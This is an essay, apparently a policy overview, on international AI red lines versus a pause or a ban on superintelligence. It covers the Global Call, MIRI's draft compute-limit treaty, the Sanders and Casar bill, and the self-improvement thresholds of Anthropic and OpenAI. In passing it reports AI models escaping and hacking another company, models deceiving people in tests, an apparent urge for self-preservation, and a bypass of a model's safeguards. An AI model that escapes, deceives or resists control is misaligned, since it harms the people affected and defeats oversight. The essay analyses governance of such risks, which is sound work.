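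Even a precise threshold may take effect too late. According to a proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), most AI tests involve tasks much easier than those needed to cause a catastrophe. It is reassuring when a model fails an easy test, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Anthropic faced this problem in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the company's automated autonomy tests that the results could no longer rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. The company then asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level worker within three months. According to a reader of *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, 11 said no, and Anthropic questioned again only the five who had leaned towards yes. The Carnegie proposal would add "limit evals", the hardest tests that developers could run in principle. In one, a model would guide an amateur through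 a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. Such tests come closer to the real danger, but they are expensive, and developers can run them only on a model that already exists.

### What the signatories agreed to

By the end of the exchange, Habryka was "a lot less confident" that the project was good. He expected confusion and conflict because people "thought they were signing off on drastically different things". He thought the organisers did not support red lines in general, since they would presumably oppose the three he had invented. He believed they wanted a fairly narrow set of policies but had not made clear which ones, and he found that "quite sneaky".

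The signatories' own statements on the campaign's website suggest that he had a point. Maria Ressa warns of "epistemic chaos", engineered pandemics and human rights violations. Csaba Kőrösi, the former president of the UN General Assembly, worries that humanity will soon meet an intelligence higher than its own. A negotiator who shared Ressa's concerns would begin with disinformation, while one who shared Kőrösi's would seek limits on the most capable systems. Under Stuart Russell's interpretation, which goes further still, companies would comply by not building AGI until it is safe.

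Segerie asked for examples of the conflations that Habryka saw and said the FAQ made clear what people were signing. This reply is only partly convincing, because the organisers preface the FAQ with a note that its answers may not reflect every signatory's views. They have also added two examples since the first 200 people signed, so someone who signed the letter in September 2025 did not agree to a red line on superhuman persuasion.

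Segerie conceded more on Habryka's prediction of conflict, writing that Habryka "might be right" and that negotiating the lines could be painful, but that humanity had managed it with other treaties. The number of signatories has grown since then, but this does not settle the question, because people who signed for different reasons have no need to argue until governments propose an actual text.

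People who sign open letters often disagree about details, as did those who signed FLI's statement on superintelligence. Such disagreement is a greater risk for the Global Call because its signatories, who include both PauseAI and OpenAI's chief scientist, differ on which AI systems to restrict.

### The missing line on superintelligence

The reader who came closest to wanting a ban argued that the most important red line "would have to be strong superintelligence". If AI systems surpassed people as far as people surpass animals, separate bans on weapons or self-copying might not keep them in check. The organisers' list prohibits specific dangers one by one, and a system far more capable than the people who wrote it would probably find a way around it that nobody had thought to prohibit.

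The same reader also worried that when campaigners with this much prestige leave superintelligence out of their examples, officials may conclude that serious people do not discuss it. Segerie's reply about needing a line on the systems that come before superintelligence did not address that worry. He came closer in his answer to Habryka, pointing out that the letter opens with the prospect of AI far surpassing human capabilities and gives loss of control its own paragraph. He thought no earlier statement with such broad support had explained these risks so directly.

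Later events give little sign that leaving superintelligence out of the Global Call made the subject taboo. FLI's statement found prominent supporters a month later, and bills on superintelligence followed. CeSIA has built a database of politicians' statements on AI from nearly 200,000 public documents, covering 19 countries and international organisations. Loss of control is the fourth most discussed risk in it, so these politicians were clearly willing to raise that fear, though they might have said more if the Global Call had named superintelligence.

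Habryka's related complaint about autonomous weapons has held up better. He thought this line had "very little to do with catastrophic or existential risk" and could make people less careful elsewhere. Since the launch, governments have agreed to draft rules on only one of the call's example lines, the one on autonomous weapons. Diplomats could present that as progress on AI red lines without having restricted any system that might escape human control. That complacency has not set in so far. France brought loss of control to the Security Council two months before the weapons decision.

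### Lines that nobody enforces

Manheim mainly objects that unenforced red lines do harm. He says companies and governments draw a line, and when AI crosses it, they draw another further on. He compares this to a joke about a shrinking reservoir with a sign that forbids anyone to drink below a certain level. When the water drops too far, the managers move the sign down five feet and call it "restructuring the baseline". In *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* he asks which red lines will be left to enforce by the end of 2026, the Global Call's deadline.

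Manheim was partly criticizing a question from *Where are the red lines for AI?* (2022), in which the writer Karl von Wendt asked what a global law against "dangerous AI" should forbid, at least until researchers know how to make advanced AI safe. Von Wendt replied that past failure is no argument against trying, just as a murder does not make criminal law unnecessary. If there is a point beyond which nobody can control AI, people need to know at least roughly where it is.

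Von Wendt also thought that he and Manheim meant different things by a red line. Manheim was describing alarms, events such as a chemical attack that should make everyone stop. Von Wendt meant rules for developers, such as a limit on computing power for training or compulsory safety tests, which a regulator can enforce before anything goes wrong. PauseAI's limits on training are rules in this sense, whereas many of the Global Call's examples describe what an AI system must not be able to do and leave open how developers should prevent it.

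Manheim answered that he was not against red lines in general. He wrote that campaigners should draw lines "with teeth" or stop drawing them, because each ignored line weakens the next. He fears that an AI-assisted chemical attack could one day kill dozens of people and the public would see it as just one more crossed line. Von Wendt accepted that people could grow numb and agreed that the world needs enforcement most, but he thought that giving up on new lines would solve nothing.

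Research that Segerie himself cites supports Manheim's claim that evidence of danger rarely leads to action. Kunal Singh and Stephen Casper traced 1,002 published findings from AI evaluations. Of the 185 that concerned a named company, only one led to binding government action. In that case, US officials had Anthropic's Fable model withdrawn for three weeks after Amazon reported a way around its safeguards. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, a discussion that does not concern the Global Call, a supporter of a pause argued that registers of models, compulsory tests and security standards matter little unless crossing a red line leads to at least a conditional pause.

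Manheim's objection also complicates Segerie's plan for a technical body that updates the thresholds. A body that can tighten a threshold when science advances can also loosen it when a company or government finds it inconvenient. An independent body would resist pressure to loosen thresholds better than the companies do, but only if the treaty protected it from the states that fund it.

Enforcement would be difficult even with political will. One of Marcus's readers observed that inspectors can check both the development and the use of nuclear weapons, and at least the use of chemical and biological weapons, but thought they could not easily see either for most AI. Another replied that governments could require companies to declare the largest training runs, which leave a visible energy footprint, but that smaller models and military systems would be harder to track. If so, PauseAI's and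 MIRI's proposals have a practical advantage, because a limit on large training runs would be easier to verify than a prohibition on deception or self-copying.

Manheim asks for less than a pause. He wants governments to be able to monitor advanced AI systems and shut them down if they later decide they must. The Global Call signatories' demand for robust enforcement is close to this, and the organisers want an international body to verify compliance. But neither of the first steps they proposed for 2026 would have created inspectors or given anyone the power to shut a system down. A General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines would have been another unenforced promise of the kind Manheim thinks does harm, unless negotiations on enforcement followed quickly.

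## What do supporters of red lines say against a pause or a ban?

The organisers of the Global Call do not appear to have published a case against a pause or a prohibition of superintelligence. Segerie has expressed reservations in replies to other people, sometimes while defending red lines against a different complaint. A lawyer and several readers on LessWrong have also raised objections. Between them, they doubt that rival states would accept a halt, that anyone can define superintelligence well enough to outlaw it, and that lawmakers would pick the right moment. One of them also thinks the word "ban" puts people off.

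### What rival states would accept

CeSIA chose red lines partly because, as Segerie put it, even rival countries have an interest in preventing the worst outcomes. A government can promise that AI will never launch its nuclear missiles without giving up anything it wants, but under a halt it would lose the growth and military advantage it expects from better models. Governments' reactions in September 2026 fit this view, since Germany and the United States both rejected a pause. That month, Donald Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

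MIRI answers that superintelligence would be a shared disaster too. Scher said in his 2025 talk that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its makers along with everyone else. If so, a limit on superintelligence meets Segerie's own test for one that rivals can accept. But leaders have to believe this, and Trump was describing something to be won.

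Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect that leaders would find the political will if they understood the danger. The Security Council meeting of September 2026 is some evidence against this, because the warnings there did not change the American position.

A halt would also threaten a much bigger industry than earlier treaties did. Scher noted that the market for CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was worth about $10 billion when states agreed to the Montreal Protocol, while the chipmaker Nvidia's stock was worth about $4 trillion in August 2025. Comparing a market's size with a company's value exaggerates the gap, but AI companies and their investors clearly have far more to lose than CFC producers did.

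A pause would also require nearly every country with advanced AI to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. By contrast, a red line against using AI in nuclear command would be worth having even if only two states agreed to it.

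Some red lines have the same disadvantages as a pause or a ban. A strict limit on AI that improves itself would be expensive for every leading company, and an AI system that can copy itself across the internet endangers everyone, wherever someone builds it. Feasibility is therefore a good argument for limits on how people use AI, but a much weaker one for the red lines on AI behaviour that deal with loss of control.

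### Defining what to ban

Segerie calls superintelligence "very blurry" and thinks developers could reach it in small steps. This is also an objection to a ban, because a law that simply forbade superintelligence would give inspectors no obvious moment to step in. But supporters of a ban could also use his remedy for red lines, which is to construct a threshold where none exists.

A LessWrong reader argued that Segerie's alternative, a red line on self-improvement, is just as hard to define. In the discussion under *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, the reader replied that companies already use AI to write code, help design hardware and evaluate models. If the line covered only fully autonomous research, a company could comply by having a person rubber-stamp the AI's decisions, which might barely slow the research. The reader suggested measuring how well AI agents run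 a small business or manage a software project, and drawing the line at a dangerous score. That would target the ability directly, though someone would still have to choose the score.

Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, made the fullest legal case in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025). She criticised proposals to ban AGI that define it as whatever could lead to human extinction. She argued that if a rule identifies the forbidden system only by its outcome, it cannot apply until the damage is done, and nobody would be left to enforce it. A campaigner could reply that the word "could" lets a regulator act earlier, but the regulator would then have to prove that the system could cause extinction, and experts disagree about that.

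Hernández wants the law to apply to facts that an official can check beforehand. Under European data protection law, a regulator can fine a company for poor security whether or not anyone intended a breach. Nuclear agreements use specific quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile's ability to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. Inspectors and export officials mostly use these figures to decide what to watch, so the figures are less like prohibitions than she suggests, but they do give everyone the same thing to measure. Her examples for AI are autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception, all of which would be behaviour red lines in the organisers' terms.

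Hernández also expects companies to exploit any vagueness. Her example is the EU's AI Act, which prohibits companies from selling or using certain systems but lets them build those systems internally, and which relies mainly on fines. She writes that multinationals already treat tax law this way, and legally do perhaps 80% of what it was supposed to prevent. Another writer had asked why a fuzzy definition of AGI should matter when courts handle such definitions all the time. Hernández answered that society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, implying that it might not survive a similar mistake about AGI.

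Readers disagreed about how specific campaigners have to be. One pointed out that Americans had campaigned for a ban on "assault weapons", while the law itself listed models, features and magazines holding more than ten rounds. Hernández accepted that a slogan can be short but criticized campaigners who still answer "anything that leads to extinction" when a lawmaker asks for specifics. She exempted some PauseAI advocates, who had told her they wanted to halt development at the current level of capability.

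Another reader saw the same gun law as a warning against detailed lists, because it banned rifles that looked military but left equally powerful hunting rifles on sale. This reader wanted the leaders of the United States and China to publish a list of forbidden steps, ban any new route to superintelligence as well, and threaten military strikes. Hernández thought a ban would fail in this way, because companies would tell their lawyers to find a way around the written text. People who helped draft the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI had told her that companies' feedback repeatedly weakened it. The threat of an air strike might well make a government obey a catch-all clause, but a company facing only a fine would probably test the clause's limits.

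### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty to show what the prohibition in FLI's statement could look like in practice. The treaty mainly limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model, so inspectors would not have to recognise superintelligence.

| Operations used in training | Rule in MIRI's draft | Existing models of that size |
|---|---|---|
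| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring | Small research models |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training | GPT-3 (about 3 × 10²³) |
| Above 10²⁴ | No one may train such a model | DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴), gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴) |

People could go on using models that already exist, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

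The limit is enforceable because the most advanced models need thousands of specialised, expensive chips. The draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, or their equivalent outside a monitored site. In his talk that August, Scher had put the limit at eight. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. New chips would be easier to track, since Scher estimates that only about three factories make their key component. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, to check whether the owner was running an existing model or training a new one.

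A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. Each country could also verify the other's compliance independently, because neither would trust the other's assurances.

A limit on computing would not stay effective for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a developer four years from now could use 10²⁴ operations to train a model that would take about 8 × 10²⁵ today, eight times the limit in PauseAI's proposal. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general AI more capable. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Scher admitted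 that verifying the research ban looked hard and called it one of the plan's weak points.

The computing limit meets Hernández's main demand, because a regulator could enforce it before any harm occurred. But she had also predicted that policymakers would settle for computing limits because they are easy to measure, and that companies would find ways around them. MIRI's research ban would block the most obvious workaround, but it would also impose controls on scientists that none of the organisers' example red lines requires.

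### How the first bills define superintelligence

Lawmakers have since had to write their own definitions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar use two in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The first covers a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, and the second covers one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

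An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower standard for superintelligence. A system would have qualified if it merely matched human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. Under that standard, a prosecutor might have argued that companies were already selling superintelligence.

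The second definition in the bill is close to what Hernández warned against. It describes an ability, so in theory a regulator could detect it before anyone used it, but nobody could safely run the full test. Sanders and Casar's bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, the same figure as in one of PauseAI's three tests. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

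The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. They closely resemble three of the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists wrote in Beijing in 2024, and are just as hard to apply. Advanced models have already deceived people in tests, so a strict court could rule that the bill already bans those models.

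In Britain, ControlAI drafted an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes the bill's definition, which covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. The definition describes loss of control in legal language but does not specify how much ability to get around an official would count.

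Both bills avoid one weakness that Hernández saw in the EU's law, because they would ban development as well as use and let courts imprison offenders. The American bill sets a maximum sentence of 20 years, and a company could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". Both campaigns still need someone to define tests for the abilities they fear, and MIRI has written down more of the necessary numbers than the organisers have.

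### The danger of banning too early

OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for months in 2019 because it feared misuse. Segerie thinks such caution was reasonable given what people knew at the time. In hindsight, though, he believes it would probably have been a mistake to ban models at the level of GPT-3, released the following year, because society would have lost a useful technology for little gain in safety. He also worried that a false alarm would make the next warning less credible.

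Segerie offered this example as a caution about red lines, but it also applies to a pause. FLI's 2023 letter and PauseAI's early proposal both set the limit at GPT-4, and companies have since gone well beyond it without a global catastrophe. The objection is weaker against a ban on superintelligence, because GPT-3 was nowhere near outperforming people at most tasks. MIRI's draft would have allowed GPT-3 with monitoring, but it would forbid training new models as large as some that are already freely available.

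MIRI accepts the risk of stopping too early. Scher compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is, so it makes sense to brake now. A PauseAI advocate similarly told Hernández that perfect red lines are hard to find and that setting them too high could end in extinction.

Scher and colleagues add a practical reason not to wait. Until someone trains a dangerous model, inspectors need to control only training. Once one exists, they also have to control who runs it and for what, which is far more intrusive. By then, more chips will also have spread, and states may have built secret facilities. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 strengthens this argument. But if those models already count as dangerous, the draft treaty no longer covers enough, because it leaves existing systems in use.

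The GPT-3 example shows only that early warnings can be wrong. Governments could later have lifted a harmful ban on GPT-3, but nobody could reverse an extinction. How much that difference matters depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt. People who think the risk is far lower will reasonably give more weight to the medicines and other benefits a halt would delay.

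### How a ban sounds to officials

The objection to the tone of "ban AGI" comes from a LessWrong commenter, not the organisers. The commenter, who claimed no expertise in AI policy and had known about the Global Call before its launch, liked that it invites governments to decide on the limits together. In the commenter's view, opponents may hear "ban AGI" as an order to shut up and listen. "People do change their mind, if you let them speak theirs first," the commenter wrote under *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*. The commenter also thought negotiators would like red lines because they get to choose where to draw them.

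That is one person's impression, and it concerns the slogan more than the policy. Negotiators would also have plenty to discuss in MIRI's treaty, since its drafters expect governments to adjust the thresholds before and after signing. Even Hernández, who thinks most talk of an AGI ban is only rhetoric so far, considers it useful because it mobilises campaigners and keeps extinction on the political agenda.

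Unlike the organisers, who removed the word "extinction" to keep heads of state on board, ControlAI warns openly of extinction and asks lawmakers for the ban it wants. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic prohibition as "a first step toward an international agreement", which Britain would then help to negotiate. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, supported the drafting. MPs who like the idea therefore have a text to introduce, while the Global Call leaves ministers to decide what to prohibit.

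ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argued for a ban in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)* (2026), where he drew comparisons with tobacco regulation and discussed how to inform lawmakers and the public. He presents the ban as limited, saying it would leave many harmless specialised applications alone. "We can prohibit superintelligence and restrict its precursors," he said in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. The lawmakers in that headline supported ControlAI's call for regulation, which is a weaker commitment than supporting a ban, but they were willing to be associated with a group that talks about extinction. The British government replied that a range of existing rules already covered AI.

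The public may be easier to persuade than ministers, since most respondents in FLI's poll of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. This suggests that many Americans are open to a prohibition if they know what would end it. Because the question included that condition, the result doesn't show how many would support a permanent ban like the one Sanders wants.

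### The Sanders bill as a test

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He announced the plan on 3 September 2026 and presented the bill on 23 September with Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the main group of left-wing Democrats in Congress. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported that progressives saw the ban as a top priority for Congress and for potential Democratic presidential candidates.

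Current employees of AI companies endorsed it too. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer, speaking only for himself, called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future".

The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Fortune considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. Sobel's bill is also unlikely to pass, because bills that British MPs introduce without government backing very rarely become law. Other Democrats with presidential ambitions chose regulation. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan to regulate AI, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies.

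Even some allies had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported. Casar acknowledged that others, including people in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to seek such an agreement with the State Department, but the pause would take effect whether or not they reached one.

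A politician can therefore demand a ban in mainstream American politics and attract colleagues, even if most of them prefer something milder. This is evidence against the view that using the word "ban" ends discussion. But it happened after OpenAI's models had escaped and hacked another company, so it does not prove that the organisers misjudged what ministers would sign in 2025.

Feasibility is the strongest objection specific to a pause or a ban, because governments have openly rejected a halt, while some red lines would require them to give up very little. The problems of definition and timing apply equally to red lines on AI behaviour, and Segerie raised both when explaining how difficult his own proposal would be to write.

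## Are red lines a step towards broader limits or a substitute for them?

The organisers and their allies make three arguments that red lines are a first step towards broader limits. Governments that agree on a few prohibitions may find it easier to cooperate on other AI risks. A prohibition on AI that improves itself may stop developers before they reach superintelligence. And if developers must prove in advance that a system will never cross a line, those who cannot will have to stop.

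Whether red lines lead to broader limits depends on what else governments agree to. The treaties that protect the ozone layer began with no limits on producing the chemicals that damage it and ended with a ban, because negotiators had built in ways to tighten them. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests did not ban underground explosions, which continued for decades.

### Groundwork for wider cooperation

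*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the companion article on the OECD's AI policy website, ends with the diplomatic argument that once governments agree on what is unacceptable, they could adopt compatible technical standards, monitor and report incidents, and prepare together for emergencies. The agreement could be a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and usually leaves detailed duties to later protocols.

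None of these next steps is a pause or a ban. The article also presents red lines as a way to keep AI development going, because enforced limits would earn public trust and prevent disasters that could "block further progress for generations". A minister could therefore support red lines to make a pause unnecessary. PauseAI, which was asking for a pause, signed the same call.

Red lines and a pause could use some of the same enforcement systems. A pause needs inspectors, records of who owns AI chips and a way to share reports of incidents. Governments that had already set these up for red lines would have a head start on a pause, but a red-lines declaration without inspectors would leave them little to build on.

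### A line before superintelligence

Segerie told readers who wanted a ban on superintelligence included that the red line on self-improvement would take effect earlier. In late 2025 he did not expect a big warning before the point of no return. The escape of OpenAI's models the next summer was such a warning, but it concerned hacking, and faster AI research may not produce a similar one.

The companies' thresholds show how hard it is to decide where such a line should go. One of OpenAI's two triggers is progress at five times the 2024 pace, which Segerie called unmeasurable in *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. OpenAI gives the example of a new generation of models, such as the step from o1 to o3, taking about four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

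Anthropic's 2025 policy instead measured effective training compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with the gains from better algorithms. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The policy's threshold was two years of such growth in one year, or 1,225-fold (35 × 35), which the company rounded to 1,000.

Because growth multiplies, doubling the pace of progress squares the growth in capability over a year, and a fivefold pace raises it to the fifth power. With Anthropic's figure of 35 for a normal year, capability would grow roughly 1,000-fold at double the pace and 50 million-fold at five times the pace. The comparison is only an illustration, since OpenAI counts generations of models and not effective compute, but a company that waits for a factor of five is waiting for far faster growth than one that waits for a factor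 of two.

Anthropic has since rewritten its threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, either of two findings is enough:

- its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost;
- AI capabilities overall are advancing at twice the earlier pace, or the company expects them to, plausibly because AI does much of the research, and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

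The earlier pace means the fastest that Anthropic had sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. In the company's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain would be 81-fold. These numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence that the threshold is lower than the old one.

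According to Anthropic's change log (2026), readers had found an earlier wording ambiguous. Doubling the rate of progress could have meant doubling what each researcher gets done. That test is much easier to meet, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

Anthropic also changed what it plans to do when its models reach the threshold. The first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. For the self-improvement threshold, Anthropic now plans measures including ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and a published risk report with outside review.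 The plan does not include a pause, although the company says it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the industry as a whole, under which developers at this threshold should make a strong case that even a leading state could not steal their models and use them to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves have no dangerous goals. But Anthropic will not commit to meeting that standard alone, because it argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It would prefer outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of every leading developer.

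This is close to the organisers' case for an international agreement. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic also wanted AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. A company can support a shared red line but decline to observe it alone.

### How close the models are

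According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which was also published in June, AI could not yet design and develop its successor without people. But Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average between 2021 and 2025. Models do not improve in proportion to the amount of code shipped, so the figure shows how much work AI had taken over but is weak evidence of the pace of progress.

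In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, it added that the factor might plausibly have exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) described the difference after METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had read both versions. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In Anthropic's example of ninefold yearly growth, a factor of 1.97 would raise growth to 76-fold and a factor of 2 to 81-fold, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart.

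METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

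The range is so wide that a company could honestly report a figure on either side of its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In its stock market filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic's models had probably crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and relied on the public version.

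Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its reviewers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company did not want to reveal information that could speed up other developers. A government enforcing a red line would need the full data, as would inspectors from any rival state relying on the agreement.

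Forecasters had also underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalled that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to accelerate progress by only 15% to 30% this year. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and estimated that AI could plausibly do nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027. Such straight-line forecasts are often wrong, but the recent underestimates give governments a reason to set a red line well before the point they fear.

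None of this would trigger OpenAI's threshold, because twice the earlier pace of progress is still far from five times. The best practical argument for a shared threshold is that, on the same evidence, one company's models may have crossed its line while another company has years of accumulated progress left before its own line applies.

Segerie has suggested that developers halt when METR's "time horizon" for a model reaches two months. The time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. An independent body would measure it. Segerie chose two months because a good researcher needs about that long to write a paper for a leading AI conference. In May 2026, when the horizon was doubling roughly every three and a half months, he thought developers would reach that threshold in about two years.

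This threshold is clearer than either company's, though Segerie calls the number somewhat arbitrary and possibly too permissive. It also has an advantage over a fixed date: if progress speeds up, models will reach the two-month threshold sooner than he estimated, so the halt would come sooner too. But a model that can finish half of all two-month research projects could already be doing much of a laboratory's work. Todd's extrapolation would put nearly full automation at Anthropic some months before Segerie's estimated date for the halt.

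### Would a signature be enough?

The organisers' example of a red line forbids AI that can significantly improve itself without human authorisation. People at Anthropic still decide which models to train, so the speed-up that METR measured happened under human authority. A red line that required only authorisation would have allowed all of it.

Formal approval would also take very little time. If a new generation of models takes four weeks, as under OpenAI's trigger, and a committee needs two days to approve it, the cycle grows from 28 days to 30. The company would still produce more than four times as many generations in a year as it did when each took twenty weeks.

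A stricter reading of the same example would limit what a system is able to do. A regulator could then ban any model capable of improving itself without permission, even if its developer always gets approval first. Negotiators would have to choose between regulating how people supervise research and regulating which abilities an AI system may have. Only the second would reliably stop development before superintelligence.

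Companies have strong reasons to prefer the weaker rule. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, AI that builds better AI is the core of the business plan in Anthropic's filing, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A rule that let managers approve each step would leave that plan intact.

Approval would slow the work if the person giving it were independent of the company, could refuse, and had to see evidence of safety first. The Beijing scientists' wording also requires human assistance, which would help a little, but a company could satisfy that by giving its staff a minor role in the research. A limit on the pace itself, like Anthropic's factor of two, would restrict rapid progress even if a person had approved it.

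### When developers have to prove safety

Red lines would restrict developers most if they had to prove compliance, as the companion article proposes. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* gives two reasons why the makers of many current language models would probably fail to do so. First, nobody understands how these models work internally well enough to predict precisely and confidently what they will do. Second, even if somebody did, the analysis would probably show that the models cross the line, because developers train them to imitate people, and accurate imitation can include unsafe behaviour, such as an apparent urge for self-preservation.

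Passing ordinary tests would not be enough, because attackers deliberately search for the few prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Even without attackers, rare failures add up. A chatbot that crosses a line once in a million conversations would probably pass a test of 10,000, but at 100 million conversations a day it would cross the line about 100 times daily.

The regulator would not need to know how to build a safe system. Nuclear regulators hold operators to their standard even if the operators do not yet know how to meet it. If AI regulators did the same, a red line would halt every system whose developer could not meet the standard, until somebody found out how. This resembles the Future of Life Institute's condition that superintelligence stay prohibited until scientists agree it is safe.

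A red line could even be broader than a ban on superintelligence. One of the article's examples is that an AI system must never claim to be a real person. Today's companies could easily train a chatbot to disclose what it is, but few could prove that no user will ever trick it into claiming otherwise. Strictly applied, this seemingly minor consumer rule would take ordinary chatbots off the market, which a ban on superintelligence would not do.

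Governments would probably not apply a red line that strictly. They would face companies with hundreds of millions of customers, and could keep the rule while accepting weaker proof. A standard of "reasonable testing" would leave most of the industry as it is, so the standard of proof matters as much as the line. Unlike an open letter, a treaty with inspectors would have to specify that standard.

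The proposal also has a gap. It asks for proof before companies release a system, so a laboratory could keep a model that fails and use it to build the next one. The OpenAI policy that the organisers cite goes further, requiring safeguards during development once a model reaches the "critical" level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

OpenAI has partly applied this burden of proof to itself. In 2026 it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its newer models. It suspended some of its training without waiting for proof that the danger was real.

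Anthropic had doubts about whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed an earlier threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, but decided in February that it had not. It still published the report on sabotage risks that it had promised as a precaution. Two weeks later it replaced the policy.

OpenAI's case is the best evidence that a specific line can lead to a real halt. It also shows how easily one company can change the terms. OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework while its largest planned training run was on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An international rule would at least require other governments to agree before anyone rewrote it.

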